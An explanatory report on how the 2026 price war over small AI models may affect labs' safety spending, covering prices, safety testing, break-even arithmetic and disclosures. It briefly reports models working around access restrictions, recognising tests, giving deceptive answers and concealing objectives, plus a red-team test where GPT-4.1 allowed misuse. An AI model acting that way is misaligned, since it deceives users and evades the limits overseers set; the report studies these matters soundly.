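# How price competition on small models affects safety investment at frontier labs

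## What small models are and what safety work they need

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text. Companies train it further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the most capable models, and the industry calls such companies frontier labs. Each of them sells a generation of models in several sizes. The small models are the versions that are cheaper and faster than the flagship, with names such as mini, nano, Luna, Flash-Lite or Haiku.

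AI companies began a price war over small models in 2026. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of one by roughly 80% in a single step. A company that earns less from each request may have less money, or less reason, to test the model and monitor its use. But the company may have found a cheaper way to run the model, in which case the price cut may not have reduced its profit. Companies mostly don't publish their safety budgets, so evidence of any effect on safety work has to come from what they publish about their tests and from what outsiders can measure.

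### Tiers, tokens and speed

A tier is one of the sizes in which a company sells the same generation of model, each with its own price and speed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced the three tiers of the July 2026 generation: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper middle option; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. A name can move to a different tier in the next generation. In GPT-6, which followed in September, a model named Astra became the flagship and Sol moved down to the middle.

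Labs offer models in tiers because customers' jobs differ. Sorting a million support emails by topic takes little intelligence per email, so paying flagship rates for it would waste money. A small model has fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, so it needs less computation to produce each word. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, it recommended nano, the smallest, for classification, data extraction, ranking and simple supporting tasks in coding.

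Buyers of small models give up some ability, and how much varies widely by task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, GPT-5.4 mini scored 54.4% and the full GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. On a test of retrieving details from long texts, mini scored 47.7% and the full model scored 86.0%.

Companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. An English word is often one token, sometimes two or three. Prices are per million tokens and are higher for output (what the model writes) than for input (what the customer sends), mainly because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one after another. At launch, GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, and GPT-6 Sol cost $2 and $10, as Franzen reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). A request with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs less than a twentieth of a cent on Luna and nine-tenths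 of a cent on Sol. OpenAI takes 90% off input that it has kept in a cache, which makes it cheaper to send the same material repeatedly, according to Pogorelec in *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026).

Latency is the wait between a request and its answer, and many buyers will pay to shorten it. A programmer who asks for a one-line correction does not want to wait a minute while the model reasons. Software that operates a computer must interpret a screenshot, choose a click and then interpret the next screenshot, so a small delay recurs at every step. In a spoken conversation, even a pause of a few seconds is awkward. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini, it argued that the best model for such work is often not the largest one.

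### How companies make small models

There are four common ways to get a small model, and a company can combine them.

- It can train one from scratch, with fewer parameters than the flagship but otherwise in the same manner.
- It can distil one. A large model, the teacher, produces answers, and the company trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate them.
- It can prune a large model, which means removing the parameters or whole layers that contribute least, usually with some more training afterwards to repair the damage.
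- It can quantize a model, which means storing its parameters at lower numerical precision. A parameter that took 16 bits of memory might then take 4. The number of parameters stays the same, but the model needs less memory and often runs faster.

The method matters for safety because it determines what the small model starts with. A model trained from scratch starts with no good behaviour, so the company has to instil all of it. A distilled model can pick up some of its teacher's behaviour, depending on which of the teacher's answers the company chose for training. Pruning and quantization compress a model that has already had safety training, and the compression can damage the behaviour that training produced.

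Companies seldom disclose which method they used, and they usually keep the parameter count secret too. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says OpenAI trained the two models with "similar methods" to Astra, a phrase that leaves open whether either model learned from Astra's answers. Outsiders therefore have little basis for guessing how far a flagship's good test results carry over to the tier below.

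### Four kinds of safety work

Alignment training shapes how a model behaves, including what it refuses, whether it is honest and whether it stays within its instructions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company gave its large reasoning model tasks it could not complete, such as coding without the necessary network access or research with a search tool that returned only errors, and rewarded it for admitting this. On a set of coding tasks built to provoke false claims, the new model gave deceptive answers 17% of the time, compared with 47% for its predecessor, o3. All the GPT-5 models, including the small ones, also learned to give "safe completions", which are as helpful as the safety policy allows, instead of flatly refusing. The company pays for the data, computing time and staff before release, and the trained behaviour then adds almost nothing to the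 cost of each answer.

Capability evaluations test whether a model can help cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. OpenAI's policy on these dangers, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds of dangerous capability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A company pays for these tests once per model, and can sometimes avoid them by arguing that if a stronger model stayed below a threshold, a weaker one very probably would too. OpenAI used similar reasoning for GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, its voice models of July 2026. It did not test whether they could speed up AI research because, according to its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), both were less capable than an existing model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, on several measures of intelligence.

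Behaviour evaluations test what a model tends to do. Testers give it a fixed set of difficult prompts, and usually a second model grades the answers. Some prompts ask outright for forbidden content. Others are jailbreaks, which try to trick the model out of its refusals, or prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a web page or email that the model may read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October document for the middle and lower tiers, covers all of these, along with conversations with users under 18, obedience to restrictions and deception of users. Companies also hire red teams, people who attack a model by hand. Red teamers tested OpenAI's voice models before any safety training, to get a baseline, and completed two more rounds as the company improved the safeguards.

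Good behaviour in a stronger model does not show that a weaker one will behave well. A model that knows less biology is less useful to a would-be attacker, but that doesn't make it more honest or gentler with a distressed teenager. Results do not carry over reliably even between models in the same tier. One of OpenAI's tests for under-18s checks whether a model avoids encouraging emotional dependence on it. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.927 and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.734, a fall that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*. Behaviour evaluations therefore also add a cost for each model, which in practice means each version. Luna had July and August versions under GPT-5.6, then September and October versions under GPT-6, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a further Luna addendum dated 29 October.

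Runtime safeguards are classifiers and monitors that check conversations while the model is in use. In the GPT-Live voice service, they check what the user says and what the model generates. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on the screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. OpenAI also reviews accounts and acts against repeated abuse. Building these safeguards is a one-time expense that can be spread across several models, but running them takes computation on every request. Any check that has to finish before the answer appears also adds latency, which buyers of small models are paying to avoid.

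Suppose that a runtime check costs a hundredth of a cent per request (an invented figure). For the request priced above, that is about 1% of what a customer pays for GPT-6 Sol and about 22% of the price for GPT-6 Luna. Testing, by contrast, is paid for once per model. A testing programme of one million dollars (also invented), spread over ten billion requests, also costs a hundredth of a cent per request, but that figure falls as traffic grows. Small models attract the most traffic, so their testing should be cheap per request. If low prices reduce safety spending, they therefore seem more likely to affect runtime safeguards than testing, at least for a model that stays on sale long enough to spread the testing cost.

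### Who uses the small tiers

Free users are the largest group. At its launch, GPT-5.4 mini served ChatGPT's free users and subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan, when they chose the "Thinking" feature. In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for both groups, with unlimited text chats (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). GPT-6 Luna began to replace it on 8 October. For voice chats, GPT-Live-1 mini became the default for free users in July, while paying users got the larger GPT-Live-1.

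Until December 2025, ChatGPT automatically passed some of free users' harder questions to a stronger model. Gizmodo covered the end of this practice in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. When Luna became the free default, The Decoder objected in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was a step up from its predecessor, which The Decoder accepted. Both points are correct, but the bottom tier also has different users now. OpenAI sold GPT-5.4 nano only to developers, through its programming interface (API), and its developer documentation, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, describes Luna as roughly the successor to the nano tier. The public now talks directly to a class of model that a few months earlier ran inside other companies' software.

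Paying users also use small models, often without choosing them. OpenAI switched subscribers to GPT-5.4 mini when they used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a large model can plan a job and delegate parts of it to subagents, helper models that work in parallel on narrower tasks such as searching a codebase or reviewing a long file. GPT-5.4 mini does this at about a third of the cost. A small model can encounter prompt injections when it reads unfamiliar files, and if it follows one, it could pass a corrupted result to the large model that relies on it. Other companies also build on small models. OpenAI described how Replit, a service for making software, runs its Free Mode on GPT-5.6 Luna, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, put its reach at millions of users.

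OpenAI counted about a billion weekly ChatGPT users in August. According to its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, only Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers can use the flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in the ordinary chat window. A flaw in Luna can therefore reach far more people than the same flaw in Astra, even if Astra, being more capable, could do more damage in any single conversation.

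### Three separate claims

The suspicion that cheap models are a safety problem bundles together three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

System cards offer direct evidence about the claim that small models get less safety work, because they list the tests a company ran and sometimes the ones it left out. A shorter list is not always worse. For example, OpenAI would probably have learned nothing new from the test it skipped for its voice models.

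A small model can score worse than a larger one on some safety tests and better on others. OpenAI tested two voice models, GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, on recorded requests from real users, chosen because earlier voice models had handled them badly. The mini model gave acceptable answers in 84% of mental health cases, compared with 90% for GPT-Live-1. The figures were 92% and 96% on self-harm, and 95% and 96% on personal data. The smaller model scored lower even though both had gone through the same published tests. In a test of whether models work around access restrictions, GPT-6 Sol did so in 28% of cases and the smaller Luna in 15.9%, as 华尔街见闻 reported, although OpenAI cautioned that the models increasingly recognise when they are in a test.

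The last claim, that price competition is the cause, is the hardest to support. A small model may get fewer tests because it is less capable, or because its maker releases a new version every few weeks. It may behave worse because a model with fewer parameters learns less from the same training. To attribute these differences to prices, one would want evidence that a company reduced its safety work on a tier as the price fell while the model's abilities held steady or grew, or that the company's own staff gave cost as the reason.

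## The 2026 price war and how it could reach safety budgets

The output price of OpenAI's cheapest model fell by more than 90% between July and September 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna became generally available in early July at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On 30 July, OpenAI cut both prices by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. On 22 September, it launched GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. By mid-November, Anthropic and Meta were selling small models at the same prices as GPT-6 Luna.

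### The price moves

In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI announced the July price cut to Luna, its cheapest tier, and a smaller cut to Terra, the middle tier. Terra became 20% cheaper, going from $2.50 and $15 to $2 and $12. The flagship, Sol, stayed at $5 and $30, and OpenAI added a mode that runs it up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price.

Axios noted that price cuts usually come months after a launch. OpenAI was under pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The day after the Luna cut, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Flash. Output that cost $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $0.28 on V4 Flash, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero*. Google had released Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite a little over a week before OpenAI's cut, according to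 Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. In the same month, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5 at Luna's original price.

Anthropic stayed out of the price war at first. At the end of July, Axios described it as the clearest exception, a company betting that developers would pay extra for safety and precision. Anthropic's cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed at $1 and $5. In August, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that Anthropic was selling a new model, Opus 5, at half the price of its most capable one, Fable 5. *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna* (Willison, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20 on 22 September, and that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna about an hour later.

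Anthropic kept its small model at the old price for ten weeks after the Luna cut. On 7 October, it launched Haiku 5.5 at a tenth of that price for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*).

| Date in 2026 | Small model | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 |
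| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5, shorter prompts | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| November | Muse Ember (Meta), shorter prompts | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | $1.50 | $7.50 |

Google is the exception in the later rows. Hydrogen, the cheapest Gemini 4 model, costs 15 times as much as GPT-6 Luna (Willison, 2026, *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*). Hydrogen also serves Google's free users and the AI features in Google Search. Google joined the price war one tier up, with Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.75 and $3.75. Constellation Research's *The most important LLM benchmark today* says this promotional price runs until 1 January 2027.

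Flagship prices fell much less. In November, OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, 20% below its predecessor, and Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.2. At the launch of GPT-5.6, an output token from OpenAI's flagship cost five times as much as one from Luna. The ratio was 100 to 1 by late September and 80 to 1 after the November cut.

The cost of a job to customers, and so Anthropic's revenue from it, has fallen a great deal, but by less than list prices suggest. Haiku 5.5 splits text into tokens differently from its predecessor, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the same long prompt came to about 1.25 times as many tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* also lists a price five times higher for prompts over 100,000 tokens. Allowing for both, Anthropic expected the average cost of a comparable task to fall by about 75%, according to 华尔街见闻's *价格暴降90%，多项测试超GPT-6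 Luna！Anthropic最便宜模型来了*. Cost also depends on how much the model reasons. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured an average cost per task of about $0.05 for Haiku 5.5 at its medium setting and about $0.21 at its highest.

### Small tiers that became more expensive

Before July 2026, the price of the smallest models had mostly been rising from one generation to the next.

| Small model | Released | Input price | Output price |
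|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | $0.05 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | $0.20 | $1.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | July 2026 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | July 2025 | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | $0.25 | $1.50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.25 | $1.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Late 2024 | $0.80 | $4.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | $1.00 | $5.00 |

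Willison (2025), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, had already noted the increase at Anthropic, where the output price quadrupled in about a year and a half. In May 2026 the investor Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, saw the same pattern across the industry. He argued that AI companies cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when cash is tight and margins matter.

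The 80% cut in July mostly reversed an earlier price increase. Luna launched at almost five times the price of GPT-5.4 nano, the model it roughly succeeded. The cut brought the output price back to $1.20, five cents below the tier's price in March. Even GPT-6 Luna costs slightly more for output than GPT-5 nano did in 2025.

But buyers get a much better model for that money. Tom's Hardware quoted a comparison in which Luna, at its highest reasoning setting, matched the score of March's full GPT-5.4 at about one-thirteenth of the price per token. A small model with the abilities of a recent flagship may need the same tests as the flagship, so the case for safety work on this tier grew as its price fell.

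If a company tested its small models lightly in 2025 or early 2026, the later price war cannot be the cause, because prices for that tier were rising at the time.

### Lower costs or thinner margins

OpenAI attributed the July cut to efficiency. GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips, which OpenAI says reduced the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains multiply, they reduce costs by about 30%, well short of the 80% price cut. OpenAI also mentions years of other improvements but doesn't quantify them. The comparison with GPT-5.4 nano suggests that OpenAI may also have set Luna's launch price far above cost.

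Tom's Hardware expected the cuts to shrink OpenAI's margins dramatically or eliminate them, pointing to the roughly $600 billion OpenAI had committed to spend on computing by 2030 and to its losses on subscriptions. Those are reasons to worry about OpenAI's overall finances, but they aren't evidence of what Luna costs to run. In a podcast interview quoted by Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that with enough usage the company could pay for training without very high margins. He was describing a deliberate strategy of earning less on each token and selling many more of them.

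Companies can also gain something other than money from a cheap model. According to Willison, in August Meta charged $1.25 and $4.25 for Muse Spark 1.2, but only $0.10 and $0.20 to developers who let Meta use their data to improve its products. A low price may therefore be an investment in data or market share, and a company that sees it that way might not expect the tier to pay for its own safety work.

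### The arithmetic of a price cut

A simple formula shows where the pressure on safety would come from. Let p be the price, c the cost of serving the model and m the cost of runtime safeguards, all per million output tokens. Let q be the number of millions of tokens sold, and F the one-off cost of safety work such as testing before release. Then:

Profit = (p − c − m)q − F

The formula leaves out revenue from input tokens and the cost of training the model. The part in brackets is the margin, the amount the company keeps from each million tokens. To repay F and break even, the company has to sell F / (p − c − m) million tokens.

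The prices in this example are real, but the costs are hypothetical. Suppose that Luna costs $0.80 per million output tokens to serve, a runtime monitor adds $0.10 per million, and one-off safety work costs $10 million. At the launch price of $6.00, the margin is $5.10 per million tokens and the company breaks even after about 2 trillion tokens. At $1.20, a fifth of the launch price, the margin is $0.30 and the company breaks even after about 33 trillion tokens, 17 times as many.

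Dropping the monitor would reduce the company's break-even volume by only 2% at the launch price, but by 25% after the cut, from about 33 trillion to 25 trillion tokens. The reduction equals m divided by (p − c), so saving the same ten cents lowers the break-even volume by a larger percentage as the price approaches the serving cost.

GPT-6 Luna's price of $0.50 is below the invented serving cost of $0.80, so either OpenAI's real cost is lower than $0.80 or it sells output at a loss. The last row of the table assumes that the serving cost has fallen to $0.30.

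| Price | Serving cost (invented) | Margin with monitor | Break-even with monitor | Break-even without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $0.80 | $5.10 | 1.96 trillion tokens | 1.92 trillion | 2% |
| $1.20 | $0.80 | $0.30 | 33.3 trillion tokens | 25 trillion | 25% |
| $0.50 | $0.30 | $0.10 | 100 trillion tokens | 50 trillion | 50% |

The monitor costs ten cents per million tokens whatever the company charges for the model, so a price cut does not increase the saving per token from removing it. But the monitor's total cost grows with traffic, from $200,000 at 2 trillion tokens to $3.3 million at 33 trillion, and a manager looking for savings is more likely to notice the larger sum. Companies that expect each tier to make a profit would feel this pressure most, while those that use a small model to win customers for larger ones might hardly feel it.

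The result also depends heavily on the serving cost. Suppose instead that Luna cost $5.00 to serve at launch and that efficiency gains reduced this to $0.20. The margin would be $0.90 both before and after the price cut, so the monitor would be just as affordable. Inferring smaller safety budgets from lower prices therefore requires knowing how serving costs changed, and OpenAI has not published Luna's.

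Frequent releases make it harder to recover the cost of one-off work. GPT-5.6 Luna was OpenAI's newest small model at the $1.20 price for less than eight weeks. To break even in that time, the company in the example would have to sell more than 4 trillion tokens a week. It could reuse much of its testing software for the next version, but it would still have to rerun the tests and have people examine the results.

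### When safety attracts customers

So far the example has treated safety only as a cost, but some customers may choose a model because it is safer. The monitor then pays for itself if the extra sales make up for the lower margin on every token. Sales have to rise by 2% at the launch price, by 33% after the July cut, and by 100% under the assumptions in the last row of the table.

The economists Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner described the general principle in *Optimal Advertising and Optimal Quality* (1954). A company with higher margins earns more from each customer it attracts, so it has more reason to spend on advertising and quality. By lowering margins, a price war reduces the reward for safety, as it does for any other improvement that costs money on each sale.

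One-off testing is less exposed to price cuts. Suppose an extra $1 million of testing would persuade some companies to adopt the model. To cover that cost, those customers would have to buy about 0.2 trillion tokens at $6.00, or about 3.3 trillion at $1.20, which is 17 times as many. But if the lower price also multiplies the model's total traffic by 17, the extra tokens needed are the same percentage of sales as before.

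Cheap models attract traffic quickly. On the day of the July price cut, Willison, a blogger and software developer, moved a public demonstration site from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Luna. OpenAI's announcement gave no traffic figures, so it is unclear whether Luna's traffic grew anywhere near 17-fold.

### Races between companies

A company also has to consider what its competitors will do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its position in the race is its capability minus its safety. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

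A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. It receives 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is its enmity, meaning how much it minds losing. At e = 0 a team is equally happy whoever wins safely, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − d. Overtaking would give the follower an expected payoff of about s − d, and letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e). The follower stays back if s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which means s is at most d/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as d/e, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2.

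Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams in a race and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. They were surprised to find that information about how close the race is can also increase it, because the leading team can then tell how much it can cut safety and still stay ahead.

The market for small models has some of these features. Rivals are close together, release models within an hour of each other, and can see where they stand from public benchmarks and price lists. The comparison is weak in other respects. The theoretical model has one prize and one possible disaster, whereas AI companies sell to millions of customers and can correct some mistakes later. It also fits runtime monitoring less well than testing before release, because a monitor on Luna costs money without slowing OpenAI's research, while testing takes time. Still, two launches on the same day are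 not evidence that either company cut its tests short.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, examines the problem without assuming a single winner. Customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products, but those incentives can be too weak, for example when buyers cannot judge how safe a product is. Companies then face a collective action problem. They might all prefer that everyone invest in safety, but each fears losing business if it does so alone.

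Askell, Brundage and Hadfield write that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain from cooperating, share in the harm if nobody cooperates, lose little by cooperating when others don't, and gain little by not cooperating when others do. A price war mainly affects the last two conditions. In the example, a company that pays for a monitor its competitors lack gives up 2% of its margin when the price is $6.00 and 25% when it is $1.20.

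Anthropic appears to reason this way about at least some safety measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) examined the company's October filing, made before it sold shares to the public. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but thinks the rest of a package called "Pacing the Frontier" is worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts it. The package concerns frontier development, so this is evidence about how the company thinks about competition but only weak evidence about Haiku.

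### Whether reputation protects safety

Anthropic has long argued that competition can have the opposite effect. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes the company's founding thesis, which holds that safety-focused companies have to stay at the frontier and that competition on safety would pull rivals upward in a "race to the top". Dubach is more doubtful about the second claim than the first.

Business customers have good reasons to reward safety. A bank that uses a small model for customer service will be held responsible for the model's answers. A software company whose coding agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions could lose its customers' data. Such buyers can ask for test results before they sign a contract, and they may accept a higher price to avoid a much costlier incident.

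A scandal over one tier also costs a company revenue from its other tiers, which the profit formula leaves out. In the example, dropping the monitor saves $10 million on 100 trillion tokens. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. If a scandal over a small model reduced revenue on that scale by even 0.1 per cent for one quarter, the company would lose more than the monitor cost. A company that sells cheap and expensive models under the same brand therefore has a reason to pay for safeguards on the cheap ones, even when their margin is thin.

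This works only if customers notice the difference, though. A buyer can compare prices in seconds, but finding out whether a runtime monitor catches most attacks takes expertise and access. Software may soon make many of these choices. An executive at the chip company Qualcomm told Axios about "intelligent routers" that would select a model for each task by capability, speed and price. Such a router would send no extra traffic to a safer model unless its designers added safety as a criterion.

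Constellation Research quoted finance chiefs talking on second-quarter earnings calls about controlling what they spend on tokens. Executives at Moody's, Synchrony and Block described monitoring, budgets and sending work to the most suitable model. None of the quoted remarks mentioned safety, but Constellation Research chose them for an article about price, so they don't prove that these companies ignore safety when they buy.

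Anthropic's prices give mixed evidence on whether customers will pay extra for safety. It charges twice as much for Opus 5.5 as OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Sol, so some customers evidently pay more for its larger models, though they may be paying for ability. But it dropped the premium on its small model, Haiku 5.5, for ordinary prompts and matched Luna's price exactly. Willison noted that Haiku 5.5 also has higher reported benchmark scores than Luna. If Anthropic believed that buyers of small models would pay extra for safety, it could have charged them more, but it did not.

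### Evidence from airlines

Airlines offer a longer record of how financial pressure affects safety. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) compared the profitability of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their later rates of accidents and less serious incidents, allowing for differences in how the airlines operated. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, and the relationship was strongest among the smaller carriers.

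The study supports the idea that a company short of money may spend less on safety even when an accident would badly damage it. Airlines had strong reasons to avoid crashes and had to meet government safety rules. But an earlier study by Devra Golbe, *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986), found no clear relationship between profits and safety, so the result is open to dispute. Poor management could also cause both low profits and accidents, so raising an airline's profits might not make it safer.

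Price competition is different from low profits. After the United States stopped controlling air fares in 1978, airlines competed much harder on price, yet accident rates continued their long decline. Better aircraft and equipment helped, and safety regulation remained in force. Airlines can compete hard on price without becoming more dangerous if their costs also fall and someone enforces a minimum safety standard. For AI models, that standard depends partly on company policy and on laws that are still new.

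Reputation should also restrain AI companies less than it restrained airlines. Plane crashes are public, and investigators establish their causes, but the maker of a small model may never find out that it gave someone harmful advice in a private conversation. On the other hand, Rose found the strongest effect among small carriers, and the companies in the AI price war are some of the best-funded in the world, so the effect may be weaker for them.

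### What companies disclose about safety spending

There is no public figure for what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic spends on safety for any single model tier, so nobody outside these companies can check whether OpenAI spent less on safety for Luna after July, or whether Anthropic spent less on it for Haiku 5.5 than for Haiku 4.5.

The published figures cover whole companies or research teams, and most are old. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its superintelligence alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received that share. Later that year, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers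 reported in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. The changes at both companies came well before the 2026 price war, and neither concerned the testing of small models.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the most detailed recent document, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people affected by its conduct. An independent trust will generally elect a majority of the directors, and the founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. These arrangements could help managers resist investors who want higher margins, but they do not commit the company to any level of safety spending.

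Anthropic's S-1 filing devotes about 94 pages to risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Some models have become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic tells investors that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

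If alignment becomes harder to measure, a company will probably have to spend more to get the same assurance about each model, including the small ones. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. The filing was written to sell shares, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do, but it shows what Anthropic wanted investors to believe.

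Anthropic has enough cash to pay for tests. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's account, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. The hypothetical $10 million for one-off safety work is less than 0.01% of that reserve. If Anthropic reduced testing on Haiku, the more likely reasons would be that managers wanted the tier to cover its own costs or preferred to use scarce staff and computing power elsewhere.

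Even internally, a company may not have a separate safety budget for each tier. One team may build a classifier that checks several models, and researchers may apply the alignment training they develop for the flagship to the small model with little extra work. Dividing those shared costs by traffic, by revenue or equally among the models would produce very different figures for Luna or Haiku.

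## OpenAI's small models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 nano

OpenAI's published safety results for the small models it released before the price war ranged from a full system card to nothing.

| Small model | Released | Where OpenAI published safety results |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | A system card of its own |
| GPT-4.1 mini and nano | April 2025 | No system card |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | A joint system card with o3 |
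| GPT-5 mini and nano | 7 August 2025 | An appendix to the GPT-5 card, and parts of its main text |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 March 2026 | An appendix added to the GPT-5.4 Thinking card |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | No results in that appendix |

### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for developers in three sizes, and *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* presented the smallest as the company's first nano model. OpenAI published no system card for any of the three, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The exemption did not depend on price tier, since it also covered the full-size model.

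An OpenAI spokesperson asked about the company's policy pointed to two documents, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. Under the first, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI concentrates on releases that could plausibly reach a threshold of dangerous capability that its existing safeguards don't cover. In the second, a 2023 post on governance, it said it would give priority only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier. OpenAI also said it had run safety tests on GPT-4.1, so the dispute was partly about publishing the results.

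These policies can justify skipping capability evaluations, but a business can't learn from them whether the model will still follow the business's instructions when a customer tries to talk it out of them. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the testing company SplxAI, argued that OpenAI should have expected many companies to switch to GPT-4.1 because it had advertised the model as a successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model for businesses.

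SplxAI ran its own comparison using a chatbot that acted as a financial adviser, with 11 security directives against such things as data leaks and harmful content. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. The researchers had written the chatbot's instructions for GPT-4o, and adding OpenAI's prompting advice did not solve the problem. New instructions worked better but took four to five hours to write. The old instructions therefore explain part of the gap, though many customers would have reused theirs too. SplxAI tested only one chatbot, and it sells this kind of service.

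A month after the launch, OpenAI published some results of its own in its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a website with scores for refusals, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicts between instructions. OpenAI described the scores as a subset of its safety results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025).

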